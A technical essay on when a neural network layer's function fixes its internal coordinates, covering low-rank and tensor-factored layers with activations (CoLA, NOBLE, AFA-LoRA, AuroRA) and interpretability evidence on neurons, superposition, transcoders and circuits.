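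Since Ax can be any vector z, Bφ(z) = B′φ(Rz) for every z. Multiplying by a left inverse of B′ gives the test condition φ(Rz) = Sφ(z), where S is invertible because the vectors φ(Rz) span the inner space. For a continuous σ that isn't affine, only monomial matrices pass the test, so the layer is identifiable.

The four ReLU neurons don't contradict this, because four weight vectors in a plane can't be independent. Nor can the weight vectors in any MLP with more neurons than inputs. In a bottleneck, random weights have full rank with probability 1. Trained weights can be checked with an ordinary rank computation, which is far easier than checking Kruskal's condition.

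### CoLA: an activation in every bottleneck

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build whole language models from these pairs in *CoLA*. They observed that the activations of pretrained models are close to low rank, so they replaced the full-size layers in MLPs and attention with Bσ(Ax) and trained the models from scratch. In LLaMA-style models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters, they report about the same performance as full-size layers, with half the compute, half the model size and 1.86 times the training throughput.

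If its factors have full rank, each of these layers has rank components that are unique up to order and scale. Other coordinates in the same model remain free. In an attention head, the only operation between the value layer's B and the output layer's A is averaging over positions, so the head's value coordinates are as arbitrary as before, even though they lie between two sets of fixed rank components.

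*LaX* (2025) notes that purely low-rank architectures often do worse in pretraining. Its linear baseline removes the activations from CoLA's bottlenecks and, in some cases, restores the model's original activations. So CoLA can move an activation into the bottleneck rather than add one. In a plain MLP, this would leave the neurons free to mix, as in DBσ(Ax), but LLaMA's MLPs multiply two branches together, and that product still rules out mixing.

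This work aims for efficiency. A follow-up, *BOOST* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), develops a better way to split low-rank models across processors and reports training 1.46 to 1.91 times as fast as with full-size layers.

### NOBLE: two cosines and a mixing matrix

A compressed pair can also supplement a full matrix instead of replacing it. Smith (2026), in *NOBLE*, trains transformers from scratch with layers of the form

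Wx + b + Bσ(Ax).

Without σ, the branch BA would simply merge into W. Smith's preferred σ has two cosine layers with a learned r by r matrix M between them:

σ(h) = cos(ω₂ ⊙ M cos(ω₁ ⊙ h + θ₁) + θ₂).

Each coordinate has its own learned frequency ω and phase θ in each cosine layer. There are four places where a change of basis could go. If we let the frequencies and phases change along with the matrices, the following survive:

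| Inner space | Surviving changes of basis |
|---|---|
| between A and the first cosine | permutations with any nonzero scaling |
| between the first cosine and M | permutations with sign flips |
| between M and the second cosine | permutations with any nonzero scaling |
| between the second cosine and B | permutations with sign flips |

Before a cosine, we can triple a coordinate and divide its frequency by three without changing the output. After a cosine, the scale is fixed, because no parameter changes the cosine's range of −1 to 1. But adding π to the phase flips the sign of the output, and the next matrix can flip it back. Coordinates still can't be mixed, for the same reason as with other elementwise functions, and the permutations before and after each cosine have to match. At rank 64, this leaves 128 continuous dimensions, one scale per coordinate before each of the two cosines.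 The same chain BMA without the cosines would have 8192.

Cosines do have a special symmetry for particular weights. Suppose that two units have the same frequency and input weights, and compute cos t and sin t (a sine is a cosine with a shifted phase). Adding α to both phases gives

cos(t + α) = cos α cos t − sin α sin t
sin(t + α) = sin α cos t + cos α sin t,

which is a rotation of the two outputs, and the next matrix can undo it. This requires two equal rows in A or M, so it can't happen when these matrices have full rank.

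If σ is a ReLU, GELU or SiLU instead, the full matrix W adds a freedom. These functions satisfy σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, so we can flip the sign of a unit's input weights and keep the layer's output the same by adding the missing linear term to W. This isn't possible while training the adapters below, because their W is frozen.

With a cosine activation, the best S recovers only about 4% of the variance after a random rotation at rank 64, compared with about half for GELU. This uses the earlier measure for normal inputs, with frequencies of one and phases of zero, which is roughly where Smith starts them. The cosine is symmetric around zero, so its average slope is zero and it has no linear part for S to recover. Smith suggests that cosines help for a similar reason, because they provide what the linear matrix beside them can't.

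In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a rank-64 branch lowered the evaluation loss from 2.513 to 2.476. The model reached the baseline's final loss 1.27 times sooner in steps and 1.19 times sooner in actual time. The branch also adds 6 to 12% to the computation whenever the model runs, since it can't merge into W. Smith compared activations in a smaller model, whose loss without a branch was 2.971:

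| Activation | Loss with one activation | Loss with two and M between them |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 2.968 | 2.957 |
| LeakyReLU | 2.949 | 2.942 |
| GELU | 2.948 | 2.944 |
| cosine | 2.943 | 2.926 |

The tanh branch has about as many parameters as the others but gives almost no improvement on its own, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gains. The other single activations perform so similarly that repeated runs might change their ranking.

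These results do not show what the fixed coordinates represent. Smith reports losses, accuracies and speeds, but does not test which inputs activate individual coordinates. The papers on AFA-LoRA and AuroRA, two fine-tuning methods, do not include such a test either.

### AFA-LoRA: an activation that fades away

An adapter with an activation between its factors can't merge into the frozen matrix after training, as plain LoRA can. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AFA-LoRA*, get around this by removing the activation gradually. Their adapter uses

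βσ(t) + (1 − β)t,

where β falls from 1 to 0 over the first 30% of training. The remaining 70% trains an ordinary linear pair.

If σ is ReLU, this function is a LeakyReLU with slope 1 − β for negative inputs. When β is above zero, the only invertible matrices that commute with it are permutations with positive scalings. At β = 0 the function is the identity, so all of GL(r) commutes with it. That group has 1024 dimensions at the rank of 32 that Li and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. The group therefore changes abruptly at the end of the annealing, but the effect of a rotation on the layer's output shrinks gradually as the slope approaches 1.

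Training could leave a trace of the earlier axes in the weights. Once the activation is gone, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix

AAᵀ − BᵀB

constant, because each step changes both terms by the same amount. Most changes of basis alter this matrix, so it would preserve some information about the basis at the end of the annealing. Adam has no such conservation law, and it can drift along symmetries of the loss, as it did in the networks without activations. The trace might therefore fade during the long linear phase.

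One could test this by putting the ReLU back into the finished adapter and measuring how much the loss rises, then repeating the measurement after randomly rotating the inner space. If the loss rises less without the rotation, the factors still partly reflect the axes along which the ReLU acted during training. Li and colleagues didn't run this test. A positive result would reveal something about how the adapter was trained, but the merged layer BAx would still be the same function in every basis.

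They did try seven placements of the activation, including before A, between the factors and after B. These are the average accuracies of Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| plain LoRA | 85.57% |
| annealed ReLU between A and B | 85.75% |
| annealed ReLU before A and after B | 86.16% |
| full fine-tuning | 87.07% |

The best placement had nothing between A and B. Its rank components were free throughout training, so its advantage didn't come from fixing them. Its activations singled out the axes of the layer's input and output instead. In reinforcement learning on math problems, the placement between the factors had the best validation score for the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, while other placements scored best at 7 and 32 billion. Some of this is probably luck, since there were seven placements and the differences were so small.

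### AuroRA: a function on weights instead of activations

A function σ "between A and B" can act on the vector Ax, as in Bσ(Ax), or on the entries of A before the matrix is applied to x, as in Bσ(A)x.

Suppose that g is an invertible function from the real numbers to themselves, and that the layer computes B g(A)x. This is linear in x. Its effective factors are B and g(A), and for every R in GL(r),

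B g(A) = (BR⁻¹)(R g(A)).

We can express this as a change in the original weights by replacing A with g⁻¹(R g(A)). For example, let g(t) = t³ and let A and B be the 2 by 2 identity. Suppose we change A to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), whose entrywise cube has rows (1, 8) and (0, 1), and change B to the matrix with rows (1, −8) and (0, 1). The product of B and the cubed A is still the identity, although the components have mixed. Applying the cube to the vector Ax instead would rule out this mixing.

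(If g is tanh, the entries of R g(A) have to lie between −1 and 1. Shrinking R by a constant and enlarging B to match achieves this, so the freedom still has r² dimensions.)

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuroRA*, use both versions in one method. They train the adapter as Bσ(Ax), then switch to Bσ(A)x so that it can merge into the frozen matrix. They call σ elementwise, but it contains a learned matrix H that mixes coordinates:

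σ(z) = tanh(H tanh(z)) + a learned spline term.

During training, the two tanh functions fix axes on both sides of H, much like NOBLE's cosines on both sides of M. After the switch, the adapter is an ordinary low-rank pair with factors B and σ(A), so any change of hidden basis in GL(r) again leaves their product unchanged.

The switch also changes the function. With one input and A = 1, a plain tanh adapter gives tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 on the input 3 during training, and tanh(1) · 3 ≈ 2.28 afterwards. Yet it hardly affected accuracy on the commonsense benchmarks, where Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B at rank 2:

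| Training | Use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| on activations | on activations | 83.8% |
| on activations | on weight entries | 83.6% |
| on weight entries | on weight entries | 82.8% |
| plain LoRA | plain LoRA | 80.8% |

One possible explanation is that the numbers inside the adapter are small. For small t, tanh(t) is close to t, so the tanh part of both versions is close to HAx. The activation would then have barely fixed the axes, even during training.

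The version that acts on weight entries throughout is a rank-2 linear adapter in an unusual parameterization. It still beat a LoRA adapter with 16 times as many parameters, so most of the gain over LoRA can't come from nonlinearity in x. The LoRA result comes from an earlier paper, and differences in training setup may account for part of the gap.

Dong and colleagues also claim to prove that their adapter can approximate a matrix M of higher rank more closely than any linear adapter with the same r. The merged adapter can't do this, because Bσ(A) is itself a matrix of rank at most r. The training version can't either, if we measure the largest error over inputs of length one. Some such input x has Ax = 0 and |Mx| at least as large as the error of the best linear adapter. The training version gives the same output for x and −x, while M gives opposite outputs, so its error is at least |Mx|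 on one of them. Although the activation fixes the axes of the bottleneck, it can't recover what A has discarded, so the proof is wrong to treat the part of M that a rank-r matrix misses as a function of Ax.

### Tensor formats

Other compression methods use more than two factors. Arrange the 1024 inputs of a layer in a 32 by 32 grid, and its outputs in another. The 1024 by 1024 weight matrix then becomes a tensor T with four indices of size 32, and we can store it in several formats:

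- *Tucker* uses a small core tensor, with a matrix attached to each of its indices.
- A *tensor train* gives each index its own set of small matrices and computes each entry as a product, T(i, j, k, l) = G₁(i)G₂(j)G₃(k)G₄(l). G₁(i) is a single row and G₄(l) is a single column, so the result is a number.
- A *tensor ring* uses full matrices at the ends too, and takes the trace of the product.
- *CP* writes T as a sum of outer products of four vectors.

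Wherever two factors in the first three formats share an internal index, which we'll call a link, we can insert an invertible R and its inverse without changing T. A low-rank pair has one such link. A Tucker layer with four indices has four of them, a train has three and a ring has four. With all links of size 8, this gives:

| Format | Numbers stored | Dimensions of freedom | Can components mix? |
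|---|---|---|---|
| low-rank pair | 16,384 | 64 | yes |
| Tucker | 5,120 | 256 | yes |
| tensor train | 4,608 | 192 | yes |
| tensor ring | 8,192 | 255 | yes |
| CP with 8 components | 1,024 | 24 | no, for generic weights |

(The ring has 255 dimensions and not 256 because using the same multiple of the identity at every link changes nothing.)

A CP layer is a Tucker layer whose core has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A change of basis has to preserve this core. With two indices, the core is the identity matrix, and R and R⁻¹ preserve it for every R in GL(r). With three or more, the core multiplies matching coordinates, as a bilinear layer does, and we already know that only monomial matrices pass through such a product. Kruskal's theorem excludes other solutions in the generic case. The four factors each have Kruskal rank 8, which gives a sum of 32, and the theorem requires only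 19.

So a CP layer can be identifiable even though it is completely linear, because the grid can make its components unique. For example, a layer might have four inputs in a 2 by 2 grid and copy two of them to its two outputs. If it copies the top left and bottom right inputs, the CP components are unique. Subtracting 3 times the second component's input weights from the first's gives the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, −3), which the CP format doesn't allow because it is not an outer product of two vectors. If the layer copies the two inputs in the top row instead, the same subtraction gives rows (1, −3) and (0, 0). This is an outer product, and the components can mix as freely as in a low-rank pair.

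Swapping two input positions therefore determines whether the components are unique. In a transformer, the order of the residual coordinates is arbitrary, and one can also rotate the whole stream, so a grid imposed on it is a convention. The format is better justified for a convolution kernel, because height, width and channel are already separate indices.

An activation can remove the freedom at the links. The *nonlinear tensor ring*, a design from 2021, puts activations between the contractions, the steps that multiply two factors and sum over a shared index. For a ring with four sets of matrices, one could first combine the input x with G₁ and G₂ into an 8 by 8 matrix, apply σ to each of its entries, and then finish the ring:

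Z = Σ xᵢⱼ G₁(i)G₂(j), yₖₗ = tr(σ(Z) G₃(k)G₄(l)).

Without σ, we could multiply Z on the left and right by any invertible matrices. The activation restricts both to monomial matrices, because any others would mix entries of Z before σ is applied. This one activation therefore restricts the basis at two links, between G₂ and G₃ and between G₄ and G₁. The links inside the products G₁(i)G₂(j) and G₃(k)G₄(l) have no activation, so any matrix in GL(8) can still change the basis at each.

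## Whether fixed coordinates are units of meaning

The table collects the results for the six operations that can stand between two factors.

| Between the factors | Surviving changes of basis | Does the function determine the factors? | What one can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | GL(r) | no, except at rank one | the product BA: its rank, singular values and output space |
| normalization, with gains folded | rotations and reflections with a common scale | no | angles between inner vectors, ratios of their lengths |
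| elementwise activation | permutations, with sign flips for tanh and positive scalings for ReLU | for tanh, yes, if no neuron is redundant; for ReLU, not for all weights | single neurons |
| power | permutations with nonzero scalings | for generic weights, if the power or the number of outputs is high enough | single units, up to scale |
| product of two projections | permutations, two scalings per unit, exchange of the projections | for generic weights in some shapes; no proof for typical transformer shapes | single units, up to scale |
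| activation inside a low-rank pair | the same as for the activation alone | yes, if both factors have full rank | single rank components |

In the last four rows, "neuron 5" can refer to a definite unit. People usually want to go further and say that neuron 5 is the neuron for some concept. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The layer's function fixes its coordinates.
2. Training places what the network represents along those coordinates.
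3. Each coordinate stands for one thing.

Theorems about gauge freedom bear only on the first premise. The other two are about what training does.

### Spare neurons

The guarantees in the table apply only to networks without redundant neurons, but a trained network may well have more neurons than its function needs. Permutation and scaling then no longer cover all the changes that preserve the function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, apart from relabeling, a broad class of function-preserving changes acts on the hidden activations through three operations and their inverses: scaling a neuron, duplicating one, and adding a new one.

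We can duplicate a neuron by giving the copy the same input weights and splitting the output weight between the two. An output weight of 6 can become 1 and 5, or 100 and −94. Deleting the first copy removes a sixth of the original neuron's contribution in the first case and almost 17 times that contribution in the second. So the effect of deleting a neuron can be as arbitrary as that of deleting a component of a low-rank pair, even though the activation prevents mixing between neurons.

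A new neuron can have any input weights if its output weights are zero. Several new neurons can also have nonzero output weights that cancel. Neither change corresponds to an invertible matrix R, because the number of neurons changes. But a fixed-width layer with spare neurons can exchange one redundant neuron for another.

Some properties are the same in all equivalent ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron with input weights w and bias b bends along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Each neuron that bends along a given hyperplane, whichever side it is active on, contributes its output weights times the length of the vector (w, b) to that hyperplane's sum. Theiss and colleagues show that two ReLU networks are equivalent under their symmetries exactly when these sums agree for every hyperplane and the leftover linear parts also agree. If a hyperplane's sum isn't zero, every equivalent network has at least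 one neuron that bends there.

This explains why the four ReLU neurons could rotate freely in the plane. Opposite neurons in that layer bend along the same line and have opposite output weights. Because the output weights for each line sum to zero, the layer can compute the same function without any particular neuron.

Even where the sum isn't zero, the function of a ReLU layer may determine a neuron's hyperplane but not the side on which the neuron is active. Since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), a neuron can switch sides if other neurons supply the missing linear term. For tanh, the function determines the whole neuron up to its sign.

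These freedoms matter when comparing networks by their hidden activations. A common method takes the inner products between the hidden vectors for all pairs of inputs and correlates this similarity matrix with another network's. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found six solutions in two families, and the similarity matrices of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. They then took a network from one family, added a neuron with zero output weights, duplicated that neuron, and scaled up both copies. The network still computed the same function, but its similarity matrix now resembled the other family's.

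If the inputs are affinely independent, then with enough spare neurons one can bring the correlation with any reference matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. A set of 100 images is usually affinely independent if each image has at least 99 pixels. In that case, 4,949 spare neurons are enough.

Weight decay should remove most of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues consider the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet, these networks have no useless neurons and all have the same similarity matrix at every width.

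Minimizing the sum of squared weights can still leave duplicates, however. A ReLU neuron whose contribution has strength c adds at least 2c to this sum, and exactly 2c when its input and output weights are balanced. One neuron of strength 6 therefore adds at least 12, as do two copies of strengths 1 and 5 together. The copies with output weights 100 and −94 would add at least 388. The only duplicates left after minimization are therefore those whose contributions have the same sign, so deleting one never removes more than their combined contribution.

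Training with weight decay isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. Theiss and colleagues also don't claim that their symmetries account for every pair of equivalent networks, and they leave out changes that involve several layers. So if a layer has spare neurons, its function fixes where it has to bend but not how many neurons bend there.

### Concepts in a rotated basis

Even if the function fixes the coordinates, the things the network represents could lie in other directions. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with *network dissection*, a method that compares each neuron of an image network with a list of predefined concepts and counts the neurons that match one. The method's inventors had already rotated a hidden layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found fewer matches the further they rotated away from the neurons.

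Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation on three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks add their output to their input and then apply a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU after the addition. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design of similar size that also has no activation after the addition. The team gradually rotated the hidden activations from the original axes to random ones and counted matches along the way.

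In the standard ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell as the basis rotated. In the version without the ReLU it stayed the same, and in the ConvNeXt it rose. The comparison between the two ResNets is convincing because they differ mainly in the ReLU. If neurons were easier to interpret than other directions only because of how we measure interpretability, removing the ReLU shouldn't have mattered.

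The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units in any basis that Godfrey and colleagues tried. So the ReLU seems to do more than choose which directions the concepts lie along. Fewer concepts may have a direction of their own when no activation cuts off negative values. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the concepts in these networks lie along some unknown set of axes, because random rotations would be very unlikely to find those axes.

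The rise in the ConvNeXt is strange because it means the network's own coordinates matched concepts less often than random directions did. The same happened at a convolution inside a block of the modified ResNet. With no activation to single out the coordinates, we'd expect them to match concepts as often as random directions do.

### Moving the axes

In nearly all networks, the activation function acts along the standard coordinate axes, so it's hard to tell whether representations are drawn to the axes themselves or to the directions in which the activation function acts. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separated the two by using activation functions that apply tanh along other directions. One of his networks had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

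The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short hidden vector and reconstruct the image from it. Bird avoided other things that could favor particular axes, such as normalization, regularization and Adam. He also put no activation function before the hidden layer he examined, so that the limited range of tanh couldn't directly push that layer's vectors towards the axes.

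To see where the hidden vectors lie, Bird counts how many fall inside a narrow cone. He rotates the cone through a full circle in the plane of two of the activation's directions, and repeats this for every pair of directions. If the vectors cluster around these directions, the count rises each time the cone passes one. In the main example, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its center line. In 24 dimensions, fewer than one in a billion randomly oriented vectors would fall inside it.

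The count was very low before training. After training, it rose and fell as the cone passed the activation's directions. When the activation used directions other than the standard axes, the hidden vectors didn't cluster around the standard axes at all. Because Bird controlled the activation's directions, this is good evidence that the activation causes the alignment, at least in small networks.

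But vectors can cluster without each concept having its own neuron. In some planes, the cone contained around 90% of the dataset. When that many images point in nearly the same direction, the direction reveals little about what is in each one. In other planes, the count stayed close to zero, so vectors clustered around only some of the available directions. Bird similarly argues that alignment across the whole dataset suggests that neurons respond to separate concepts, but that the data must be divided by concept to establish this. When he did this, he found some neurons that each responded to a single kind of input.

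### Do separately trained networks find the same neurons?

If training placed concepts along the axes in one natural way, two networks trained from different random starts should end up with the same neurons in a different order. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports evidence against this. Neurons in separately trained networks matched poorly, even though retraining couldn't repair a rotated layer.

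The match between networks was nearly constant for ResNet20 from its normal width up to 32 times that width, although wider networks might be expected to match better because they have room for every useful neuron. This was surprising because another sign of similarity does improve with width. When one network's neurons are reordered to fit another's and the two sets of weights are averaged, the resulting network works much better if the original networks are wide.

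But averaging also worked better in wider networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks was random. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise better, and a second network added to the first acts partly as noise. So good performance after averaging is weak evidence that two networks have the same neurons.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reach a more positive conclusion. They pair the neurons of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, a neuron can be split among several partners. They then gradually rotate one network's activations and measure the correlation again.

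The correlation was highest in the original basis and fell steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. This was true for two ResNet20 networks with different random starts, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16 (a different architecture), and for networks trained on different sets of images. If each network's axes were arbitrary, rotation should have made no difference.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams show that neurons match better than rotated neurons do, and they describe the bases as similar but obviously not identical. The earlier experiments compared trained networks with random ones, and the random networks usually matched each other better than the trained ones did. That baseline is hard to beat if a random network's neurons all respond to much the same properties of an image, such as its overall brightness, because nearly any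 pairing then gives a high correlation.

Part of the drop under rotation may also have nothing to do with matching neurons. A neuron after a ReLU is often zero for most inputs, while a rotated coordinate mixes many neurons and has a roughly normal distribution. Variables with such different distributions can't be highly correlated. For example, a neuron that is on for 1% of inputs and off for the rest can have a correlation of at most 0.27 with a normally distributed variable. So rotating one network would lower the correlation even if the two networks shared only the general shape of their activations.

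The results of Godfrey and colleagues for five-layer networks also suggest a partial match. They paired neurons one to one and allowed each a positive scale. Their similarity scores imply an average cosine of about 0.71 between the activations of paired neurons in an early layer, and about 0.38 in a later one. (A cosine of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Because ReLU activations are never negative, even unrelated neurons have a cosine above zero.)

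The later neurons of two image networks matched significantly better when the networks shared the same frozen first two blocks, even though the remaining blocks trained from different random starts. This held for ConvNeXt models and vision transformers. Both have a residual stream, so the first blocks may set coordinates that the later ones then use. Several sets of neurons seem to work about equally well, and chance differences early in training seem to determine which set a network learns.

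### Superposition: several features in one neuron

A coordinate could be fixed and aligned with what the network represents, and still respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, describes small networks that learn to do this when each feature is rare.

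Two ReLU neurons can store three features. Let a, b and c be 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let the neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(a + c) and h₂ = ReLU(b + c).

If only one feature is present at a time, the neurons' values are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (1, 1) for c. The next layer can recover all three with ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The scheme fails when features occur together, since a and b together give the same values as c. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, a and b occur together in only 0.01% of them.

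Both neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. The first responds to a and c, and the second to b and c. The layer is still identifiable, because both factors around these neurons have full rank. Another basis would be no better, because three features can't each have their own axis when there are only two axes.

Spare neurons and superposition are opposite problems. A layer with more neurons than its function needs can divide one job among several of them, while a layer with too few has to use the same neuron for several jobs.

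### Splitting a neuron's weights

If a fixed neuron has several meanings, we may be able to find them in its weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes a method for this called ROTATE, which never runs the model on text. It uses the model's vocabulary, the list of words and word pieces (tokens) that the model can output. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's final matrix gives each token a score for how strongly the neuron promotes it.

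Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that neurons representing one clear concept tend to have very large scores for a few tokens and little effect on the rest. They measure this with kurtosis, which is also a common measure of outliers in the residual stream. Among neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing one concept, the median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

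ROTATE starts with a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a vector v of the same length that has high kurtosis but is close to w in direction. Avrahamy and colleagues call v a *vocabulary channel*. ROTATE then masks the tokens that contributed most to the result and searches again, until it has found 50 channels. Together, the channels reconstruct w with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

ROTATE searches for v by applying a reflection to w and, despite its name, doesn't rotate the neurons into each other. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so this doesn't restrict the search. The channels it finds depend on the balance between high kurtosis and closeness to w. A vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and the layer's function doesn't determine which one to use.

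This choice is not entirely arbitrary, because the model outputs a separate probability for each token. The vocabulary, unlike the residual coordinates, therefore can't be rotated without changing what the model does. The channels get their meaning from these fixed token axes.

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one in words. It then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. They counted a channel as faithful if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. As a baseline, they took directions from sparse autoencoders that resembled the neuron's weights and described them in the same way or with existing descriptions. These are the shares of faithful descriptions for 100 random neurons per layer:

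| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best autoencoder baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE also scored higher at explaining the whole range of a neuron's activations, with 0.49 to 0.60 compared to at most 0.49 for the autoencoders. The comparison favors ROTATE somewhat, because the autoencoders were trained to describe the residual stream rather than neuron weights. In three of the four layers, 42% to 54% of the channels failed the test.

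In the most relevant experiment, Avrahamy and colleagues subtracted one channel's direction from a neuron's input weights and measured the neuron's activations again. The neuron stopped responding to that channel's texts but kept responding to others. So these neurons have several separable functions. The separation is cleanest before the activation function, where w·x is a sum of the channels' contributions, because the output of the activation function is no longer such a sum.

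### Neurons or learned directions in circuits

Many researchers stopped analyzing individual neurons because of superposition and turned to directions learned by sparse autoencoders. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this shift may have been premature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits* in Llama 3.1 8B, which are small sets of units that produce a particular behavior. If a circuit is good, the behavior remains when all other units are replaced with their average values and disappears when the circuit's units are replaced instead.

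The main test compared circuits built from an MLP's neurons with circuits built from the coordinates of its output, on the task of making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Only one matrix separates the neurons from the output, but the neurons have fixed axes, while the output is in the residual stream, whose axes can be rotated freely. The circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller.

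Arora and colleagues suggest that the fixed axes explain the difference. The axes probably matter, but the MLP also has several times more neurons than output coordinates, and most of its neurons are nearly inactive on any given input. This would make small circuits easier to find in any case.

The neurons also did as well as sparse autoencoders once Arora and colleagues used a better estimate of each unit's importance. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuits. Earlier studies had often used the output coordinates to represent circuits without learned directions, so they underestimated what one can do without an autoencoder.

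In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on more than half of 50 such questions.

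These experiments show that single neurons can have large and understandable effects, but not that neurons have only one meaning. All the prompts in a test are about the same thing, so the test may reveal only one meaning of a neuron that has ten unrelated ones, and the neuron would appear to have just that one.

A *transcoder* is a wide replacement for an MLP, trained to produce the same output while only a few of its units, called features, are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 58% of all feature activations for the smallest model and 83% for the largest. In early layers there were hardly any copies.

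Measuring this requires one input direction per neuron, but a neuron in a gated MLP has two, its gate vector and its value vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the sum of the two vectors for positive activations and the difference for negative ones. The sum and difference are the eigenvectors of a bilinear unit if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. One can rescale the value vector freely, so the sum is well defined only after fixing the lengths. This shouldn't produce false matches with a single neuron, but it could hide real ones.

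The copies were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts on the same layer. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, the number that appeared in both rose only to 22,000, and slightly fewer than half were copies. (Both transcoders in a pair imitated the same language model, so this says nothing about whether separately trained language models share neurons.)

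Much of the rest seems to depend on how training starts. In one type of transcoder, many features that weren't copies of neurons stayed close to their random initial directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neuron directions instead, the share that ended up at least roughly aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. So quite different sets of features can imitate the MLP equally well. Having nonlinear units with fixed axes evidently isn't enough to make a transcoder's training find one particular set of features.

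It's not very surprising that transcoders rediscover neurons. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, a few of which are much more active than the others, so a transcoder can imitate the MLP well with few units by copying those neurons. The copies therefore show that neurons are efficient units for describing what the layer computes, but each neuron could still have several meanings.

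Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of units directly, keeping only the most active neurons for each token:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| preserving the model's next-token predictions | neurons better, after training a linear correction |
| reconstructing the MLP's output | transcoders better |
| classifying text by using a few units | neurons equal or better |
| one meaning among the strongest activations | about equal |
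| one meaning across all activation levels | transcoders better |
| having a unit for a specific two-word phrase | transcoders better |

A neuron can reliably respond to a phrase while responding even more strongly to other things. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron that best distinguished text with the phrase from text without it. These neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each neuron most contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

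The copies support the same conclusion. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a feature that copied a neuron was typically active only a third as often as the neuron. This is partly because transcoders keep few features active, but a feature may also leave out some of the neuron's meanings.

In one example, the same model had to translate the Russian word for "red". At layer 22, it activated three polysemantic neurons and none that represented only red. The transcoder did have features for red, each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined one of the neurons on inputs where the corresponding feature was also active. Its activations on these inputs formed a clear cluster, separate from its responses to unrelated things.
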